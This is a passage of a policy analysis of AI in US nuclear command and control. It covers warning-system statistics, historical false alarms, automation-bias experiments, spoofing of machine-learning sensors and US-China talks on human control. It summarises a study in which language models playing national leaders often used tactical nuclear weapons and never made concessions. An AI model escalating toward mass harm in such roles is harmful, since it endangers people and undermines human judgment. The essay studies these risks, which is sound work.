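He then gives reasons to doubt that the oceans will become transparent. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and equipment, and they also have to be quiet. Communicating under water is difficult, so a drone that hears a submarine may not be able to report it in time. An adversary would need an enormous number of sensors even to follow British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints. An attacker would also have to destroy the submarines at nearly the same time, because any that survived could fire back.

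Horowitz considers the outcome uncertain and says that faster progress in AI would increase the danger. The average respondent to the 2017 survey of AI researchers that he cites expected algorithms to need about 45 years to do research in mathematics. Algorithms are already doing it, which is a reason not to be complacent. But better software cannot by itself give a drone a longer-lasting battery or carry a radio signal through deep water. Navies keep their best detection methods secret, so public evidence cannot settle the question.

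If tracking did improve, automated launch would be a poor remedy. If each submarine's chance of survival in the illustration above fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the chance of retaliation would fall to 0.77, and making the decision to retaliate certain would raise it only to 0.81. With a survival chance of 0.1, it would raise the chance of retaliation from 0.38 to 0.40. Automation adds less as the submarines become easier to find, because it cannot launch missiles from submarines that have been sunk. The real figures could be worse, since a method that finds one submarine would probably find others of the same design.

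AI might also help an attacker find truck-mounted missiles by combining drone images of the launchers with other intelligence. The attacker would still have to track many launchers at once across a large country and hit them before they moved. The United States has no such missiles. Its land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations, so an attacker doesn't need AI to find them. The danger therefore applies to countries such as Russia, China and North Korea, whose fears of American AI are a separate matter.

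None of the five limits would make American submarines easier or harder to find. An adversary would track them with its own software, computers and sensors, and an American promise about NC3 does not bind it. The defences are quieter submarines, more of them at sea, decoys, and ships and aircraft that hunt the drones. The Navy could use AI for all of these even under a full ban, because they lie outside NC3.

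If the submarines became easy to find, the missiles in silos would matter more, and the president would have a stronger reason to fire them before an attack landed. Lowther and McGiffin's argument about time would then be much stronger. Horowitz expects governments to take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are more confident that they can retaliate. If he is right, keeping submarines hidden also makes it easier for the United States to honor its promise of human control.

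## What AI in warning and decision support does for credibility

Most of the AI that American officers want would be used before the president decides anything, to sort sensor data, guard networks or draft strike options. The launch ban and the human-decision rule allow all of these uses, so any loss of credibility would have to come from the advice ban, the warning ban or the full ban, which are broader.

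These limits do not change the president's freedom to order or refuse a strike. They could still affect an adversary's calculation if the adversary came to think the United States might miss an attack, learn of it too late, or have no plan the president was willing to use.

### The case for AI in warning

Depp and Scharre argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. In a crisis, satellites and radars may produce more data than analysts can process. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, as Agahi describes, and detect odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. On this view, banning AI from warning systems would slow the combining of data, let some attacks go unnoticed and use up part of the few minutes the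 president has to decide.

Adversaries may also be getting faster. In an August 2026 speech reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Admiral Correll warned that AI could help them improve cyberattacks and speed up targeting, leaving less time for decisions. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, wants AI in missile tracking and interceptors to counter faster and more manoeuvrable weapons. Its concern is missile defence, but nuclear warning systems must also detect these weapons.

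Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that machine learning reorganises existing data and cannot produce new facts. A learned filter might find the faint trace of a low-flying cruise missile in cluttered radar data, but the United States would need another radar to detect a missile flying outside its radar coverage.

There also seems to be no public estimate of how much time AI would save, and part of the delay comes from officers and the president talking to each other, which software can't speed up much. Even one extra minute could be valuable, though. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary, notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first days, and there was time to discard them. This tendency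 is also a reason for caution, because a computer's quick assessment could become the idea everyone fixes on.

All of this matters mainly for launch under attack, since submarines at sea can wait for an order.

### How much an alarm should change the president's mind

How much the president should believe an alarm depends on the quality of the warning system and on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior.

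Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and on a day without one it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real by dividing the chance of a true alarm by the chance of any alarm:

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09.

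So only about 9% of alarms would be real, even though the system seems very accurate, because attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones ten to one. The table shows how that share changes if better software cuts false alarms tenfold, and if the prior probability of an attack is higher.

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance an alarm is real, with false alarms at 1 in 10,000 | The same, with false alarms at 1 in 100,000 |
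|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (an ordinary day) | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 (a severe crisis) | 99% | 99.9% |

On an ordinary day, a warning from the better system should make the president much more confident that an attack is real, but a 50% chance of an attack is not enough to justify a launch. A second sensor helps far more. If it is as good as the original, fails independently of it and also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9% to 99.9%.

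AI could undermine dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two independent types of sensor. If one machine-learning program interprets both the radar and the satellite data, a single flaw could produce two matching false reports, and the second would add almost no confirmation. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of a "dual algorithm" requirement, under which two independent programs, trained on different data, would have to agree.

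In a severe crisis the president would have good reason to believe a warning from either system. The better system is still safer because it lowers the chance of a false alarm over a ten-day crisis from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

But the crisis figures depend heavily on the prior, a judgement about the adversary's intentions that missile-tracking software does not supply. If advisers put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will treat an alarm from the older system as 99% certain when the chance that it is real is only about 50%. The false alarm rate may also be higher in a crisis than in peacetime, because forces are moving and an enemy may be jamming sensors or feeding them false signals. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, an alarm would be real only about half the time, even with a prior of 1 in 100.

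Fewer false alarms would therefore improve safety a lot but add little to the credibility of retaliation. With or without this improvement, an adversary planning a surprise attack in peacetime could expect the president to hesitate after a single alarm, and in a crisis it should expect him to believe the alarm.

Missed attacks are more relevant to credibility. Raising detection from 99% to 99.9% would hardly affect an adversary's decision to attack. But if today's sensors missed half of all low-flying cruise missiles, an adversary that knew this might think it could kill the president before he heard of an attack. Software that closed the gap would give the president time to leave Washington or pass on his authority. This is the best argument against banning AI from warning systems, though it depends on a weakness that outsiders can't measure.

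### False alarms that people caught

On 5 October 1960, a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. Officers had good reason to doubt the report because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

On 9 November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the sensors directly and found they had detected no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip twice made warning displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but again the sensors had detected nothing.

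In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. It had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought there were too few missiles for a real attack, and ground radars had detected none, so he reported a malfunction.

Lin argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 tape for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains the same data an attack would produce, so only someone who could look outside the data could tell it was false. The argument is convincing if the AI gets its data from the computer running the tape. A program with its own connection to each sensor might have noticed that the radars and satellites had reported nothing, which is roughly what the officers did.

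A program that looks for anomalies could also have flagged the jumping numbers of 1980. AI would have been less likely to catch the errors of 1960 and 1983, because engineers had not foreseen them and probably would not have included them in the training examples. Radar data also would not have shown that Khrushchev was in New York. The history supports using AI as an extra check on the sensors, with people who know the political situation still judging the result. It does not show that those people are reliable, because a false alarm that nobody caught might have started a nuclear war that no one survived to record.

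### Errors that are hard to trace

Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues for caution in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He accepts that AI could improve early warning, but he worries more that it would give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

Nobody can readily check a learned model's reasoning. Lin explains that a model can classify a radar track as resembling a missile but can't provide a causal explanation that an officer could test. The problem is worse because engineers can train the model on data from many test flights and space launches, but not from a large nuclear attack.

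Errors can also build up. If one program misreads an image, a second may use the result to estimate what an enemy unit is doing, and a third may put that estimate into a summary for commanders. The summary may no longer show how uncertain the original reading was. Shanahan expects such errors to reach nuclear decisions from outside NC3 as well, and warns that leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading.

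The Pentagon has already used AI outside official NC3 systems, for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran, as Depp and Scharre said when they revisited their argument for War on the Rocks in 2026. A ban on AI in warning that covered only official NC3 systems would not affect those uses.

An incident from the spring of 2026 shows how such an error might affect military operations. According to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, which attributes the account to the Department of War, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that an analyst had apparently used a chatbot. Few details are public, but if the account is right, a tool with no connection to NC3 could have started a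 confrontation between two nuclear powers.

Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, such as a chatbot, contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. A disclosure rule would be easier to adopt than a ban and would reach beyond NC3, but it would work only if analysts kept track of which earlier reports had used AI.

### New ways to deceive the warning system

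An adversary could try to feed machine-learning software data designed to make it misclassify what sensors detect. The adversary might make a harmless object look like a missile, which could start a war by mistake, or make a missile look harmless. Hiding a missile is the greater threat to deterrence, because an adversary confident it could do so might risk a strike on the American leadership.

Here a ban on AI in warning systems could make deterrence stronger. Older software can be hacked too, but engineers can work out which inputs trigger its hand-written rules, and they have had decades to find its flaws. The United States could get much of this benefit without a ban by running the older filters alongside the AI ones. An attacker would then have to fool both, as long as officers investigated whenever the two gave different results.

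Other kinds of deception target people. Shanahan warns of faked recordings of leaders and of disinformation written to distort the signs that analysts watch for. AI Frontiers notes that US and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. Removing AI from American warning systems would not stop this, but software that detects fakes might help.

### Whether people check what the software reports

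During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Humans were in the loop both times, but Depp and Scharre say the operators did not fully understand the automated system they were running. The fear is that officers in a warning centre, or a president, would defer to AI in the same way.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use such advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person judged whether the aircraft in a series of pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

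In most of those rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They changed them more often when the task was harder and less often if they had done well in practice. A well-tested human adviser persuaded them more than a well-tested algorithm, but among advisers still in testing, the algorithm persuaded them more.

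Participants with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after advice from it. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into an index. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those at the top. They conclude that people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, and learn its limits as they know more.

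The experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias than its title suggests, because the main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. On average, participants got only 2.65 of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The 23% also includes rounds in which the adviser presumably agreed with their first answer, giving them no reason to switch, so it is a poor measure of how often people gave in when an adviser contradicted them.

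*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military sample was less prone to automation bias. The paper warns that risk can come from senior commanders as well as individual operators, since commanders could choose a flawed system or set bad rules for using it.

These experiments are better evidence about a junior officer classifying radar tracks than about a president. An officer does similar tasks repeatedly and can train for them. A president has little practice, receives the software's output through other people, and faces far higher stakes. He might rely on the software because he has no independent knowledge, or distrust it because so much depends on the answer. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise.

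Both overtrust and distrust of AI warning software would affect credibility. A president who trusted the software too much would be more likely to launch under attack, but also to launch by mistake, while one who distrusted it might ignore a true warning. An adversary has no good way to tell which kind of president it faces, so counting on hesitation would be rash.

Some of the danger depends on how the software words its findings. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that detects signs that a crew is fueling a missile. If the screen reads "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. If it reads "preparing to launch", the software has added a conclusion about intent that its data do not support. A ban on AI in warning systems would prevent this, but so would a rule that software report only what it detects and show officers the underlying data.

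### Software that drafts the president's options

The advice ban may affect credibility in a different way, because a president's willingness to act may depend on his options. A president who would refuse to order any of the large strikes in his book might order a smaller one that fitted the situation. If an adversary believed this, faster planning of such options would raise *w*, its estimate of American will. This would matter most for extended deterrence, where will is most in doubt.

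Whether AI planning adds credibility depends on how much time human planners have. Before an invasion of an ally, there may be days or weeks of visible preparation, enough for them to draft new options. Minutes matter most after a massive attack on the United States, but that is also when an adversary has the least reason to doubt the president's will. AI planning could add credibility in cases between these two, for example if an enemy used one nuclear weapon against an allied base and the president wanted a limited response within hours. Even then, the adversary would have to know or suspect that the president had such an option.

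A ban on AI advice might therefore have a downside, but the United States could offset much of it by preparing more options in advance. Lin considers AI much less risky for choosing targets ahead of time, when people can check its work, than in real time. He also thinks AI is better suited to problems with a measurable answer, such as finding a flight path, than to recommending a course of action, which involves judging what an enemy intends. A narrower ban could reflect this distinction by letting software calculate routes but not recommend strikes.

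### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Some planning software might use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, tested how three of them behaved in simulated nuclear crises between two superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the opposing leaders, both of whom had nuclear weapons. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

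Each turn, every model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Some scenarios had a deadline.

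The models often used nuclear weapons in the games. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against its own copy.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
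| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident made its choice more extreme. No model ever made any of the eight concessions available. When one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

In 95% of the study's games, both sides made nuclear signals, which could mean putting forces on alert without using a weapon. Press coverage has often focused on this figure. AI Frontiers, which is critical of the attention the study received, wrongly repeats it as the share of simulations in which models "reached for the nuclear trigger".

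The commentary mainly objects that the study assumes a role for AI that no leader would allow. It argues that politicians trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, or to follow a machine's advice when they disagree with it. It adds that there are no data on nuclear war from which a model could learn. The argument is persuasive about handing over the decision but less so about advice, because software can influence a leader without contradicting him, by shaping the intelligence he reads or leaving out an option.

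The design has other limits. The models played leaders rather than advising a human. Every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to keep escalating. With no human players, the simulation cannot show whether people would have been more restrained. Payne does cite an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Newer models, or the same ones with different instructions, might also behave differently.

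Payne reports that conflict sped up when both sides found each other highly credible, but the evidence is thin. The finding relies on the game between two copies of Claude, which reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible, but their game lasted the full 40 turns.

The effect of deadlines is more relevant to a president with ten minutes to decide. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects. Still, a model that gave cautious advice without time pressure might recommend something very different in an emergency, and a military that had tested it only under those conditions could badly misjudge it. That risk supports a ban on advice from language models,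 at least until someone has run better tests.

### What a full ban would add

A full ban would also remove AI from maintenance, message routing and cyber defence. Lin proposes six signs that a use of AI in the nuclear forces is less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can check it against known facts.
- The rest of the system works without it.
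- There is a way to limit the damage if it fails.

He does not rank these signs or combine them into a score, but he thinks a use with more of them is more likely to make sense.

AI is much better suited to predicting when a missile part will wear out than to judging whether an attack is under way. In judging an attack, the stakes are enormous, no company does anything comparable, and officers have only minutes to review the software's result.

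Cyber defence falls in between, and a full ban on AI could harm credibility most there. If adversaries use AI to find weaknesses faster while American defenders cannot use it to find and repair them, an attacker may become more confident that it can cut the links needed for retaliation. AI for cyber defence also has two of the signs of lower risk, since companies use similar tools and staff can often check an alert by examining the affected computer.

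The risk is greater if the software can act by itself. A program that disconnected a suspicious computer within a second might stop an intruder, but it might also cut off a command post just as the president tried to reach it. If AI could find flaws and alert staff, but only a person could disconnect anything that carries launch orders, the system would keep most of the protection without letting an enemy trigger a disconnection by fooling the software.

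## Whether a promise of human control is believed, and what it buys

Deterrence needs both a threat to retaliate against an attack and a promise, which strategists call assurance, not to attack an adversary that holds back. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has little reason to hold back. Supporters of human control argue that it makes the promise easier to believe, and so strengthens deterrence even if it makes retaliation slightly less certain.

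### Why an adversary might attack out of fear

Schelling illustrated what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would like to leave, and the householder would like to let him, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or even because he thinks the other expects him to. Two governments in a crisis could reason the same way if each thought it better to strike first than to be struck. With automated launch, each would have to worry about the other's software as well as its intentions.

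The earlier arithmetic can include this fear. Suppose, for illustration, that an adversary would gain 10 by attacking and puts the chance of retaliation at 0.9. Retaliation would cost it 600. An American first strike would cost it 1,000, because every American weapon would still be available. If it attacks, it can expect

10 − 0.9 × 600 = −530.

If an adversary holds back, its expected loss is *f* × 1,000, where *f* is its estimate of the chance that the United States will strike anyway, on purpose or by mistake. Holding back is the better choice if *f* is below 53%.

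If automated launch raises the chance of retaliation to 0.99, attacking looks worse, at −584, and the adversary holds back until *f* reaches about 58%. But if fear of a malfunction raises *f* by more than 5.4 percentage points, automation brings the adversary closer to attacking. In the first British experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of accidental use by over 13 points.

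The limit on *f* is high in this example because striking first does not help the adversary much. If a first strike could destroy enough American weapons to reduce the adversary's losses from retaliation to 200, the adversary would do better to attack once *f* passed 17%. Submarines at sea therefore provide assurance as well as retaliation, because they reduce what an adversary gains by striking first.

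People can also reconsider a computer's warning. Nathan Orlando's article in *Survival* (2026) explores the part that human judgement has played in averting nuclear use. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov spared the United States when he decided that a satellite warning of an American attack was false. Each side benefits when the other side's officers can doubt their computers, so an adversary might value an American promise to keep humans in charge.

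However, the promise provides little reassurance today. The adversary in the earlier example sees a 1% chance that the United States has a secret launch machine. If such a machine would misfire in one crisis out of ten, it accounts for only a tenth of a percentage point of *f*, and even a fully believed promise would remove no more than that. Because the United States is not known to have such a machine, banning it can calm few fears, just as it does little damage to credibility. A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly argues that avoiding a "Skynet" scenario, in which AI takes control of nuclear weapons, does little about the real risks of unintended launch.

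Even under the human-decision rule, a president who believes a false warning could launch by mistake. A ban on AI in warning systems might reassure an adversary that considers AI unreliable, but it might worry one that expects AI to reduce false alarms, since that adversary would be the victim of a mistaken US launch.

### When fear of an accident is useful

A frightened opponent may give way instead of attacking, which is the weak point in the case for assurance. For this reason, Schelling thought too much safety could weaken a threat.

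Whether fear leads an opponent to surrender or to attack depends partly on what the opponent can do to escape the danger. American troops in an ally's border region create a risk that the enemy can avoid by not advancing. An automated launch system that is always on might fire by mistake whether or not the enemy advances. To coerce an opponent with such a system, a government would have to make it clearly more dangerous after the opponent crossed a line than before. The British respondents' answers gave no sign that automation made giving in more worthwhile.

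The risk of accident may also be more useful to an aggressor. In their War on the Rocks article, Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as fundamentally defensive but say a state could also automate its threats to protect a conquest, as in their Estonian scenario. Such a state wants its opponents to fear that events are beyond anyone's control. The United States mostly wants others to leave its territory and allies alone, and they are more likely to do so if they feel safe doing it.

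Extended deterrence is the exception, since an American president might want to use the risk of losing control to protect an ally. A believable ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would remove one source of that risk but leave others, such as soldiers in the enemy's path.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) offers some early evidence on how people use machines to send such signals. In its war game, players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict and put them on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. So it does occur to people under pressure that handing control to a machine shows determination. But the systems' speed also led to unintended escalation.

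RAND drew two other lessons that favour human control. Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Machines will also probably be worse than people at interpreting the signals that deterrence depends on, especially attempts to de-escalate. This matters for assurance because an adversary that decides to back down needs the other side to recognise that it is doing so.

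The game was exploratory and had no nuclear scenario, so it cannot show how a nuclear crisis would go. It does suggest that a government that increases the autonomy of its forces to look resolute may create more risk than it intended.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A promise can reassure an adversary only if the adversary believes it. Theorists call a message cheap talk if a liar can send it as easily as an honest government can. A costly signal is one that a liar would lose a lot by sending. Fearon's two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands, apply to promises of restraint as well as to threats.

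CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies this idea to AI and extends the list to four types:

- **Tying hands.** A government commits itself in front of an audience that can punish it for going back on its word. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is an example, if a weak one.
- **Sunk costs.** The government pays at the outset and cannot get the money back. It might build an extra command centre so that it has less need of a machine.
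- **Installment costs.** The government takes on a series of future payments, such as a yearly inspection of its warning software.
- **Reducible costs.** The government pays at the start but can recover some of the expense later. Software that officers can interpret may be dearer to develop and then save money by being easier to test.

The nuclear examples are illustrations, but they show how little the United States has given up so far to make its promises of human control believable. Those promises are mostly public statements. Breaking one might embarrass a president if voters found out, but they could hardly punish him for a programme they didn't know about.

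A promise not to do something one never planned to do is especially uninformative. Suppose that an adversary sees a 5% chance that Washington secretly intends to automate launch. A government with no such plan always makes the promise, and one with a plan makes it nine times out of ten, because lying is cheap. By Bayes' rule, after hearing the promise the adversary should put the chance of a secret plan at

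(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.045.

Its estimate has fallen only from 5% to 4.5%. If sending the signal required giving up so much that a government with a plan would send it just one time in ten, the estimate would drop to about 0.5%.

An adversary would learn much more from a refusal. In this example, only a government with a plan refuses, so a refusal would reveal the plan. Real governments also refuse for other reasons, as the American vote against the UN resolution shows, but withdrawing an old promise without explanation would still be alarming. The United States may therefore gain little by repeating its promise, even though dropping it could remove a good deal of reassurance.

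### Lying about software

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, could count Russian and American missiles and bombers. Nobody can count software that way. A computer looks the same with or without a program that can order a launch, and an engineer can install that program after the inspectors leave.

General-purpose AI makes this harder still. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Because civilian models are easy to convert to military use, it is hard to tell why another state is building one. A large American AI programme is therefore poor evidence of what the United States is putting into NC3.

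A government might falsely claim to have automated launch, which would be cheaper than building a real system and could not cause a misfire. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) notes that the perceived potential of AI can affect deterrence whether or not the capability exists. A government might also secretly build such a system and deny having it.

A promise of human control makes it harder for a government to claim falsely in a crisis that a machine controls its missiles. The government would be admitting that it had broken its word or had been lying all along, and its opponent could reasonably suspect that the new claim was the false one. This may be the most useful thing Washington gets from China's half of the 2024 statement, and it doesn't require inspections.

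Building an automated system and denying it would usually be pointless, because a system that nobody knows about deters nobody and still carries the risk of accident. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret, and a government might also want to be sure of retaliating for its own peace of mind, or plan to reveal the system during a crisis. But the United States has less need of such a system than most. If Horowitz is right that governments confident in their ability to retaliate are more careful with AI, an American denial is more plausible than one from a state with a vulnerable nuclear force.

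The same logic makes broader promises harder to believe. Software that filters radar tracks or drafts strike options works just as well in secret, so a government that had promised to give it up would have a motive to cheat. American officials have also said publicly how much they value AI. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". An adversary that read this would probably doubt an American claim to have removed machine learning from all of NC3.

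It is less clear how much an adversary would care. A 2020 commentary in C4ISRNET, a defence trade outlet, estimates that at least 93 of up to 240 American NC3 systems could use deep learning, a form of machine learning, though it says the designers had announced no plans to do this. It argues that systems that did so would be less credible, at least at first, because they open new routes for attack and a state cannot easily show others what its software can do. If this is right, a ban on AI in NC3 could strengthen American threats. But the commentary doesn't test the claim, and an adversary that can't tell how American software works also can't count on it to fail.

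*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the nearest thing to a test, a set of crisis simulations in early 2023 that randomly varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. Different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, and players kept combining diplomacy, economic pressure and other means. The simulations concerned AI in general, and people might react more strongly to a machine that can launch missiles. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an adversary would change its plans because the United States had added a machine-learning filter to a radar or removed one.

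### Making the promise easier to believe

Evidence that reassures a cautious adversary may also help one that is planning an attack. For example, to prove that a person must approve every launch, a government might have to reveal who that person is and how the order travels, which is what an enemy would need to know to prevent retaliation. Each way of supporting the promise has to be judged by both how much it reassures and how much it would help an attacker.

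Congress could turn its statement of policy into a binding ban on automated launch. This would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker, who presumably already assumes that a person makes the decision. AI Frontiers points out that laws can be changed or ignored. But repeal usually requires a public vote, which would give other governments some warning. A president who secretly broke the law would need everyone who built and paid for the system to stay silent.

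The Pentagon could publish procedures stating which decisions need a person, what that person must be shown, and whether an officer has to check any option that software drafts. An adversary would then learn what the United States meant by human control. But details such as the number of officers involved, their location or the time they have would help the adversary plan a decapitation strike. Publishing who may decide would be safer than publishing how the decision reaches the forces.

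The United States could make its promise of human control more believable by holding exercises in which software reports an attack and officers reject the report. Foreign governments watch American exercises, and a government that relied on a machine would have less reason to pay for regular training. An exercise can show that people are able to make the decision, but not that no machine could make it in their place. It may also reveal how long the checks take and which aircraft and radio links are used.

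**Exchanges between militaries.** Officers from two countries could compare what they mean by human control without discussing any particular system, so an attacker would learn little from the talks. Governments still have no agreed definition, as Su and colleagues note. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), the Fudan University scholar Tianjiao Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on one, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The talks would make it harder to excuse a breach as a misunderstanding, though they would not prove that either side was telling the truth.

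Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. One simple form would be a launch circuit with no data connection to warning or planning computers, so that a person had to enter the code by hand. This is the most promising kind of physical evidence of human control, because it is easier to confirm that a cable is missing than to inspect a program. But an inspector who traced the circuit would also learn where to cut it. Two governments could discuss the design in general terms and keep the wiring secret, but then each would have to take the other's word that it had installed a firebreak.

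Kimball also wants independent audits of how militaries use AI in nuclear operations. American auditors with security clearances could examine everything and publish only their conclusion. That might satisfy Congress, but Beijing would have little reason to trust them. Foreign auditors would be more convincing abroad, but they would see the system's weaknesses. Any audit would cover only the version of the software examined, so it would have to be repeated after every major update.

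None of these measures would let an adversary verify that the United States has no automated launch system. A binding statute and talks about definitions seem the most worthwhile, since they would make breaking the promise more damaging to the United States while giving away almost nothing. Domestic audits would also help somewhat, because each additional auditor could expose a lie. For the broader bans, where secret cheating would bring an advantage, even all of these measures together might not persuade a suspicious government.

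### Whether the US–China dialogue covers nuclear command

The United States and China have recently created a forum that might serve for talks about definitions. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The dialogue is an unlikely place to discuss nuclear command, though, because its first session, in September, was part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

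The leaders met again in Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes both governments' accounts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Chinese government called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments also announced a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons.

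The Chinese account of the summit included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan, in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), reads this as echoing the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The new statement is broader, because it covers all AI, and vaguer, because it doesn't specify any decision that a person must make. The agreement has no means of verification or enforcement, so Lonergan classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate.

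Whether the US-China incident channel covers nuclear command depends on what counts as an incident, which the two governments had not publicly defined by mid-November 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, word should quickly reach both leaders, but nothing public shows that the governments have agreed to this.

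Sisson and Jiang had proposed more specific rules shortly before the summit, after taking part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and a military hotline for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported that neither government had officially endorsed the proposals.

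Statements in November left the matter open. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on the 10th that the US and China had held technical-level talks on AI and had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. He was asked separately about a possible meeting with Russia and China that might cover nuclear weapons. Just before Trump and Xi were due to meet on 18 and 19 November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Bessent expected the next AI talks to cover testing advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command". That phrase could extend to nuclear weapons, but he did not mention them.

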